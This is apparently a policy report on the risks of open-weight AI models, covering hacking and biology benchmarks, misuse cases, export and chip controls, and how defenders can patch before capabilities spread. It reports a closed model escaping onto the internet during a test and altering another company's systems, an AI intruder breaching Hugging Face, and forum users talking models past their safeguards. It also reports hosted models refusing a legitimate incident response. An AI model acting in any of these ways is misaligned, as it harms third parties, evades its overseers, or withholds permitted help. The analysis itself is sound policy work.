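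Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, and those two models came out roughly a year after Claude Opus 4. If biological skill rose steadily in between, GLM-5.2 is well past the level that led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards. This inference relies on different tests, and it would fail if they no longer distinguished between good models. It is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 experiments with gpt-oss, which found that several open-weight models performed similarly to one another and, on a test of laboratory know-how, came close to human experts.

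None of this shows that a novice with GLM-5.2 could carry out an attack. The tests mostly involve answering specialist questions or finding mistakes in a written procedure. A person who wanted to cause an epidemic would also need materials, equipment, practical laboratory skill and enough judgement to notice when the work had gone wrong, and would have to avoid attracting attention. In its own announcement, Anthropic said only that it could not rule out such a danger, which is different from having observed it.

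Adler accepts that access to laboratory materials may limit attackers more than people expected, and that very few people want to commit such an attack. He doesn't find this comforting, and points out that Anthropic's tests included obtaining useful materials. A model can raise the risk without excelling at every step. If it helps with planning and troubleshooting failed experiments, it reduces the skill a person needs.

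In biology, the condition on other inputs is therefore the one that matters, and we have the least evidence about it. Researchers could learn more by watching novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model than by writing harder questions. Until they do, it is reasonable to say that published models already give expert-level answers to biology questions, but not that they give people the ability to carry out an attack.

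### Documented misuse

In the clearest documented misuse of open-weight models, people have altered image generators to produce fake sexual images of real people. The evidence on hacking varies in strength.

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. The attack may not have involved open weights, because an agent is the software that lets a model use tools and act, and open-source agents can also run on closed models. The Japanese institute refers to reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked. That bears directly on the condition about hardware, because such attackers neither own the machines nor pay for them. It doesn't establish how much the models contributed to any damage.

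The GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed in October is weaker evidence. Somebody had marketed it for cyberattacks, which shows that a supplier expected demand but not that anyone had used it successfully.

Posts on hacking forums are weaker evidence still. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that soon after GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to get around its own limits, while others only had to claim they were protecting their company. The users' screenshots show that they were interested and that the safeguards were weak, as the laboratory tests had also found, but they are not evidence that any attack succeeded.

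But Baker added that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found in real attacks was not very good, and that most criminals didn't yet have the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted. He was speaking in June, two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so his remark doesn't cover that model. Still, it suggests that a capability can be public for some time before criminals make much use of it.

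These reports don't show how common misuse is. OpenAI can publish what it learns about attackers on ChatGPT, but Z.ai can't see private use of GLM-5.3, and victims who see the malicious code usually don't learn which model, if any, wrote it. Incident reports will therefore tend to undercount misuse of open-weight models relative to closed ones, but the amount they miss is unknown and could be small.

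### Where developers can still withhold a capability

One reading of 2026 is that it is too late to keep advanced hacking tools from attackers, who already have copies of the public ones, so holding back another model mostly deprives defenders. Another is that each higher level of skill can still be withheld for a time, even if lower levels are already public. AISI took the second view in July, when it treated the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

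The first reading is correct for scams, short hacking tasks and attacks on small, weakly defended networks. It is now largely correct for exploits based on known flaws too, but this became true only very recently. On July 23, the UK and US institutes reported that the best open-weight model achieved no arbitrary code execution on the V8 tasks. Thirty-six days later, the weights of a model that could do so were on Hugging Face, and the July result was no longer evidence that open weights posed little threat.

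The second reading is correct for long attacks that succeed reliably, especially against well-defended organisations. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three of a similar set of thirteen, which is a large gap even allowing for differences between the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowed it in November by matching Mythos 5 on better-defended simulated networks, though neither model finished the hardest one. A developer that holds back a model well above this level is still withholding capabilities that published models lack, but probably not for long, given the usual lag of a few months.

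Even if a capability is already public, releasing a smaller model with the same skills would increase the risk because it could run on less powerful hardware.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, defends openness by arguing that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more, The Next Web reports. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He says attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. His rule is too late for the levels at the top of the table below, which published models have already reached, but it still makes sense for the levels they haven't.

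| Capability | Do public weights reach it? | Do safeguards hold it back? | Can the relevant people run it? | Is another input scarce? | Can developers still withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scam messages and simple scripts | Yes, even small models | No | Yes, on a laptop | No | No |
| Solving short, difficult hacking tasks | Yes, since GLM-5.2 at the latest | No | Yes, on rented machines | Some skill in combining the steps | No |
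| Attacking a small, weakly defended network | Yes, but unreliably | No | Yes, on rented machines | A first foothold, which criminals can get | No |
| Exploiting known flaws in a browser engine | Yes, since GLM-5.3 | No | Yes, for groups with some money | An unpatched target and a way past the sandbox | Largely no |
| Completing long attacks reliably against good defences | Not yet | Probably not, once weights are public | Probably, on rented machines | Depends on the defender | Yes, perhaps for months |
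| Answering expert questions in biology | Yes | No | Yes, on rented machines | No | No |
| Enabling a novice to carry out a biological attack | Unknown | Not reliably | Probably | Probably materials and laboratory skill | Unknown |

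## What governments, hosts and chip suppliers can still control after release

To use an open-weight model, a person has to get the weights, find machines with enough memory, and either operate those machines or pay someone else to do it. Most people rely on a company for at least one of these steps. That company can refuse to serve them, and a government can order it to refuse.

Governments can block the easiest route to a banned open-weight model, which is the one most users take. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, goes further and rejects the common view that nobody can enforce a ban on published weights. He argues that criminals would have to download the model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. This is too strong, because people also share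 weights over BitTorrent, and some own or steal the machines they need.

### Download sites, hosts and clouds

If a government orders Hugging Face to remove a model, casual users lose the obvious place to find it, and businesses learn that they should stop using it. But like a developer's withdrawal of a model, the order can't affect copies already downloaded or download sites abroad. An order could keep a popular model from determined users only if it came before the first upload.

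Hosts that run an open-weight model for paying customers have most of the powers its developer gave up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't work and recognise that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. This is good advice for dealing with people who lack the skill to run a large model themselves. But any company can offer the same open-weight model, so a banned customer can move to another host, perhaps in a country with looser rules.

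People who don't want a host to watch them can rent servers and install the model themselves. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how many processors they use. It normally doesn't look at what they run, because few businesses would put confidential data on servers that the cloud company inspects. Identity checks would stop a careless criminal, but a careful one could use a stolen card, a foreign cloud or hijacked machines.

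In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help hackers. The proposal never took effect, and the reports would have covered only training. A customer running a finished model looks much like any other customer renting a few processors.

### What it takes to run GLM-5.3

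Cloud companies and chip suppliers have more control over models that need a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that can exploit known flaws in a browser engine, has 753 billion weights. Quantisation reduces the memory needed to hold them. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes of memory.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H200s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
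| 16 | 1,506 GB | 11 |
| 8 | 753 GB | 6 |
| 4 | 377 GB | 3 |
| 2.3 | 217 GB | 2 |

The model also needs some memory for the text it is processing. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the 16-bit version needs two servers, while the 8-bit version fits on one and leaves 375 gigabytes free. A user can rent one of these servers for tens of dollars an hour.

The smallest version would even fit in the ordinary memory of a 256-gigabyte workstation, without any data-centre processors, but it would run very slowly. At five tokens a second, for instance, an attack that needed a million tokens of output would take more than two days.

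Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware "to operate at full capacity". A company needs that much hardware to serve thousands of customers, but a single attacker doesn't. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, presumably to run it quickly for many simultaneous users. At four bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which ten H200s could barely hold.

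Newer, smaller models reduce hardware requirements more than compression does. If models that run on a gaming computer continue to match new frontier capabilities within about a year, cloud companies and chip suppliers will have only about that long to restrict access to each one.

### Why export controls miss published weights

Governments can also require a licence to export a technology. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that such controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, "but only at the right chokepoints"; the weights themselves are a poor one.

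US export rules generally exempt "published" technology, meaning technology that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, roughly twice as many as the most advanced models of the time had used. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the category excluded any model whose weights were already published, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer could therefore have published its weights without the licence it would have needed to send them privately to certain foreign customers.

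The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It abolished the category on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Removing the exemption would not have solved the problem, because a licence system relies on exporters knowing their customers, and developers that publish weights don't know who uses them. Just Security points out that export controls would force developers of open models to check their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

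Closed models are much easier to control this way. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had no way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally" through a secret letter, and it is unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export at all.

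The government lifted the restriction after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) cites this as evidence that such a restriction is hard to maintain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. No letter could have restricted GLM-5.3 in the same way, because no single company runs every copy.

### Chips and the rule of November 2026

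Chips are easier to control than weights because somebody has to manufacture and ship each one. US policy on selling them to China has changed direction several times. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing Chinese purchases of some advanced chips, including the H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that suppliers need a licence to sell to Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

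Chinese companies could still rent chips in somebody else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19 and is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The government also now requires licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that they could be diverted, but it exempts qualifying American companies.

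Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, or 95 servers of the kind that can run GLM-5.3.

The government counts linked data centres together, which matters most for training because training a very large model usually takes thousands of closely connected chips. Copies of a finished model can run in unconnected places. The rule could therefore seriously obstruct Chinese developers that want to train their next model abroad, but it does almost nothing to stop people from running a published one.

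The rule might even lead to more open releases. Webster says limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve all their users while training new models. If they lose rented capacity abroad, they will have another reason to publish weights and let customers run the models on their own machines.

### Recall in Europe and shutdown in California

Some lawmakers seem to have assumed that a developer can still control its model after release. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means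 getting it back from the businesses that use it or disabling it.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot fully recall it, but it can delete its own download page, close its service, ask other sites to remove their copies, and warn businesses that it knows have built on the model. Changing the licence wouldn't help much. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use although their licence forbade it.

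The Act doesn't specify whether a developer has complied if it has done everything in its power but copies still circulate. National authorities could order European businesses to withdraw products that use the model, but they would have no practical way to find a copy on a private computer.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models, because misuse is so hard to monitor. A developer with money or customers in Europe might also be more careful before release if it could face a recall order.

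California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of training and of the models and derivatives they controlled. A developer that had published its weights could therefore have complied by switching off its own copies, even while others kept using theirs.

To limit the danger from other people's copies, SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care before release. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Like the chip rule of November 2026, the cluster requirement would not have applied to someone running a finished model on a single server.

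### Three proposals in Congress

Three US proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Its comparison mentions no separate treatment of open weights in any of the three. If the same rules applied to all models, the powers to act before release would work equally well for open and closed models, but the powers to act after release would work less well for open ones.

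- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. For an open-weight model, this would be the regulator's last chance to keep the weights private.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* traces its original version, introduced in July, to a 269-page discussion draft. That draft included cybersecurity studies focused on open-source models, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.
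- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would also give the government what Representative Sara Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The developer of a closed model could obey such an order within minutes. The developer of an open-weight model could stop only its own service, so the government would also need the power to give orders to hosts and cloud companies.

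The same proposal would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. With open weights, a court might first have to decide whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else has retrained it.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is delay. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months. American approval rules would also do little to constrain a developer that publishes its weights from China, except through its American hosts and customers.

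For now, the federal government has only the voluntary framework it adopted in August, which apparently exempts open-weight models from review. MacCarthy thinks this exemption makes no sense and gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests. If anything, it needs them more, because Meta could not withdraw the model after release.

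### Whether a ban would stop attackers

One aim of people who want to ban Chinese open-weight models is to keep American businesses from depending on Chinese suppliers. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the Chinese strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications: give away the weights, sell the products around them, and make customers dependent on the supplier. A ban could serve this aim quite well, because most of these businesses obey the law. It would achieve less for businesses that run their own copy, since they depend on the Chinese developer mainly for the next version.

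The other aim is to prevent misuse. Tony Peng, an AI reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Anthropic's chief executive has made a similar objection.

MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some criminals ignore the law, and that banning dangerous models would drive them underground, where few ordinary users would look. The comparison with guns is weak, because smugglers have to move every gun separately, whereas one copy of a model can supply everyone. The comparison with illegal images is better, because police can't delete every copy of those either, but websites remove the ones they find and the threat of prosecution deters many people.

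How well a ban would work also depends on who wants to misuse the model. A ban could prevent a good deal of casual misuse, since many people would give up if a model became hard to find. It would delay a ransomware gang by little more than an afternoon, because the gang already breaks the law and has money to rent machines. A person planning a biological attack might have few technical skills, but would probably spend months preparing and could spend a day finding a torrent.

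Meanwhile, law-abiding defenders would lose the model completely. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused to help. A ban covering GLM-5.2 would have made that illegal. Peng is largely right about determined attackers but too pessimistic about casual ones. A ban makes the most sense for a model that many casual users would misuse and that defenders could easily replace.

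MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and data centres are the main gap in enforcement, and recommends working with China to close it. He also suggests that the United States allow open and closed models onto its market only if they comply with American safety rules, which would give China a reason to negotiate.

### China's rules and signals

China's government can stop most of the leading open-weight developers before they publish, which an American ban cannot do. Webster has no doubt that it has the means, and infers that officials did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. The same presumably applies to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published eleven days after Webster's article appeared, despite having warned about the model's hacking skills.

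China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, covers both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues find that it focuses mostly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for unexpected abilities. China has well-developed rules for AI services hosted inside the country, but these don't apply to copies that people run abroad.

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". That phrase goes back to a Chinese government plan from 2017, before today's language models existed. Xi also called for "security and controllability" and for better measures against loss of control, so Webster disagrees with observers who took his remark as a commitment to open weights whatever the risks. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how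 to balance them.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown. The Chinese government already monitors the internet closely, the country's models have some political censorship trained into their weights, and few individuals could afford the hardware to run the best ones.

Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. But Beijing did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, even though the model roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking.

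## Preparing society before a capability spreads, tested on software security

After a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes public, potential targets can still make themselves harder to attack. A company doesn't need control over the model to fix flaws in its software, keep backups or practise restoring its systems.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this preparation societal adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

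Adaptation reduces the harm a public model can do, but it doesn't restore control over the model. If a bank repairs a flaw, nobody can use a model to exploit that flaw against the bank. But an attacker still has the model, without safeguards or monitoring, and can try to use it against another bank.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules for developers and hosts act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

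- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from an attempt that succeeds.

In one example, a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret documents. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, and the threat of prosecution may deter the criminal. As a defence, the company can train staff to recognise such emails and require a second person's approval to open sensitive files. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them. For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

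Open weights make it harder to deter attackers with the threat of punishment, which is one kind of avoidance. No host keeps records that could link an attack to a user, so the attack has to be traced by other means. Most defences and remedies work equally well against attacks that use open or closed models. For example, a hospital's backup generator supplies power whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, a closed model or no AI.

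Adaptation can also preserve benefits that restrictions would remove. Bernardi and colleagues point out that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to have fewer of them.

But people have to notice a threat, choose a response and carry it out, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that each step can fail. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with the old ones, and some of the damage may be permanent.

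### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time available for this work. While only closed models have a dangerous capability, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests using the time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, build defensive tools with the best models available, and plan how to recover from a major attack. She isn't a security expert and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

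Society can lengthen the buffer at either end. Developers can delay the spread of a capability by keeping new models private, and researchers can forecast the capability earlier so that defenders start sooner. Earlier forecasting has the advantage of not withholding a useful model from anyone.

Toner doubts the buffer will be long enough if AI advances very quickly. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could spread before defenders were ready, or require changes they found too hard to make.

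She also considers that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

### How much protection a delay buys

A simple model shows when a delay is useful. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to attack a large group of vulnerable systems, and an open-weight model gains it L months later. In the meantime, defenders repair the systems at a steady rate that halves the number still vulnerable every h months. When the open weights arrive, the share still exposed is:

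exposed share = 2^(−L/h)

| | h = 2 months | h = 6 months | h = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 5 months | 18% | 56% | 75% |
| L = 10 months | 3% | 31% | 56% |

Five months is a realistic value for L, since AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. Doubling L to ten months nearly eliminates the exposure if repairs are quick, but if repairs take a year to halve the number of exposed systems, more than half remain exposed.

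Halving h reduces the exposed share on arrival by as much as doubling L, but it is better over the longer run because faster repairs continue to help after the weights are public. The total exposure from then on is h/ln 2 × 2^(−L/h). With L = 5 and h = 12, this is equivalent to every system being exposed for 13 months. Doubling L reduces it to about 10 months, and halving h reduces it to about 5.

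Some owners repair their systems faster than others. If h is 2 months for half of the systems and 12 months for the other half, 46% are still exposed after five months and 30% after ten. By then, 95% of the exposed systems belong to the slow group. A longer delay therefore most helps the owners who would have repaired their systems anyway.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **A late start.** If defenders need two months to begin, the exposed share for L = 5 and h = 2 is 35% instead of 18%.
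- **Systems that nobody repairs.** If these make up a fifth of the total, the same share is 34%, and no delay can bring it below 20%.
- **Differences in importance.** A power station counts the same as an office printer.
- **Attackers with other means.** Some can steal access to a closed model or find flaws themselves before the weights are public.
- **New flaws.** Each version of a program can introduce more of them.
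- **Information in the repairs.** The model assumes that fixing a flaw tells attackers nothing, but a published fix can show them where the flaw is.

### Firefox as a favourable case

The web browser Firefox is among the easiest widely used programs to protect, because its developer, Mozilla, has a large security team and most copies update automatically.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 security bugs that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the bugs that AI models found was 20 years old.

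Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It rates a bug high if the bug causes a dangerous kind of crash during normal browsing, without checking whether anyone could build an attack on it. An attacker also usually has to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection. These figures therefore don't mean that Mozilla prevented 180 break-ins.

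Mozilla could move this fast because it had started early. Anthropic had sent it a first batch of bugs in February, and Mozilla then built a system that used AI to search the code, ran tests to confirm each suspected bug, removed duplicates and passed the rest to engineers. The system was already working with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, when Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview. Even so, more than 100 people had to contribute code, and few software projects have that many.

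Mozilla also benefited from having earlier changed Firefox's design to block a whole class of attacks, instead of fixing each bug of that kind. Mozilla's records show Mythos Preview repeatedly trying such attacks and failing. A change like this protects users from bugs that nobody has found yet, so it is useful even if the buffer turns out to be short.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mozilla had delivered its April fixes long before then.

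### Project Glasswing's backlog

Most software has fewer people to repair it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. According to Fasano and colleagues, participants found more than 10,000 flaws.

Anthropic also does its own searches of open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

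| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible software flaws, most of which no outside reviewer had checked. Security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those.

VulnCheck, a security company, gives a harsher count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and called this "a staggering failure". But the 217 include only flaws whose details Anthropic has made public. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco used the model to find a flaw in its own product and quietly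 fixed it, the fix would appear in neither count.

The count of 629 patches is therefore the better figure for open-source software, but it is still low. Even if all those patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, 61% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. In the exposure model, that implies an h of at least seven months, so about 60% or more of flaws would still be open when equivalent open weights arrived after five months. The real patching rate may be somewhat better, since some reports are probably wrong and Anthropic may not know about every fix.

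AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but it hasn't given maintainers more time to deal with them. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

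### The surge in recorded flaws

Maintainers and researchers record flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in 2026 by November 9, nearly twice the roughly 48,000 for all of 2025.

Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws, so a company can reasonably begin with those. But if the number of recorded flaws doubles and that share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

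VulnCheck also traced 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. It presents this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the figure would also be low if the project had worked, because attackers gain little from a flaw that everyone has already fixed.

### From a published fix to an installed one

A fix protects users only after they install it. In an open-source project, engineers first add the fix to publicly readable code. The project later releases an update, which users then have to install. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. During the gap, an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed the update.

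Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, collected figures on how long this takes.

| System | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Firefox, for 18 fixes released in early 2026 | A median of 19 days from public fix to release, then an automatic download and a restart |
| Office computers that use Microsoft's Autopatch service | 7 days until 90% of computers have been offered the update, and a forced restart on day 11 |
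| Business software in general | Often many weeks or months |
| Industrial controls and medical devices | Often the next scheduled maintenance, or whenever the manufacturer supplies an update |

Carelessness is only part of the reason for the delay. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test that an update won't crash their systems, and that many updates require shutting something down. A factory that promises continuous production can't shut down every week.

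These delays used to be tolerable because attackers were slow too. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after disclosure, and 16 of them had taken attackers a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do this work in hours. Given 18 Firefox fixes, it built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. It also built eight exploits for Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000. The Firefox tests ran one component without the browser's usual protections, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a user's computer.

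Real attackers have become faster as well. According to Digital Today, Google's *M-Trends 2026* report describes attacks on two software tools, one starting 20 hours after the flaw became public and the other less than 10 hours after. Updates that take weeks would come too late to prevent attacks this fast, though the speed doesn't prove that the attackers used AI.

### Epoch AI's test of an open-weight model

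By October 2026, attackers no longer needed a restricted model to exploit the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 attacked the complete Firefox browser. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

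GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Opening the attacker's web page in Firefox would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Neither the model nor any company hosting it refused to do the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

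The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox part of the project, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay some of that, though a criminal group could spread the cost over many attacks. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success. They think a stronger open-weight model might do better, and Moonshot published one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a few days later.

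The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that had not been made public. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in its October 27 release, which should make similar attacks harder. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Their experiment does show that repairs can also help attackers, whereas the exposure model treats every repair as pure gain. When Mozilla publishes hundreds of fixes in a month, each one gives attackers a hint about the flaw it repairs. They can read the new code to learn about a flaw they would otherwise have had to discover themselves. Finding more flaws therefore helps users only if the fixes reach them quickly.

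Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues think weekly updates may still be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until an update is ready and spend less time on trial versions. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, which rely on outsiders to review their code.

To reduce the number of flaws that need fixing, Xiao and colleagues also recommend rewriting important components in languages such as Rust, which prevent common memory-handling mistakes. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in the products they run, without waiting for the manufacturer. That could help owners of products that manufacturers no longer support. But installing its own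 patch on a ventilator would be risky for a hospital, and testing the patch properly first would be slow.

### Who gains from open weights

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case of defenders benefiting from an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI system that got in through the company's data-processing software, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal networks over a weekend, reaching a limited set of internal data. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the break-in.

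The staff turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to help because their safeguards, in the company's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Running GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

Supporters of open models drew broad conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes chief executive Clem Delangue calling open source "the fastest way" to give all defenders the capabilities attackers have. David Sacks argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the company was more modest in its own disclosure. It advised defenders to have a capable model installed and checked before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against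 safety measures on hosted models".

OpenAI traced the attack mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with some safeguards switched off. The case is good evidence that open weights can help a victim, but it is no evidence about how much they help criminals, because the intruder was not an open-weight model.

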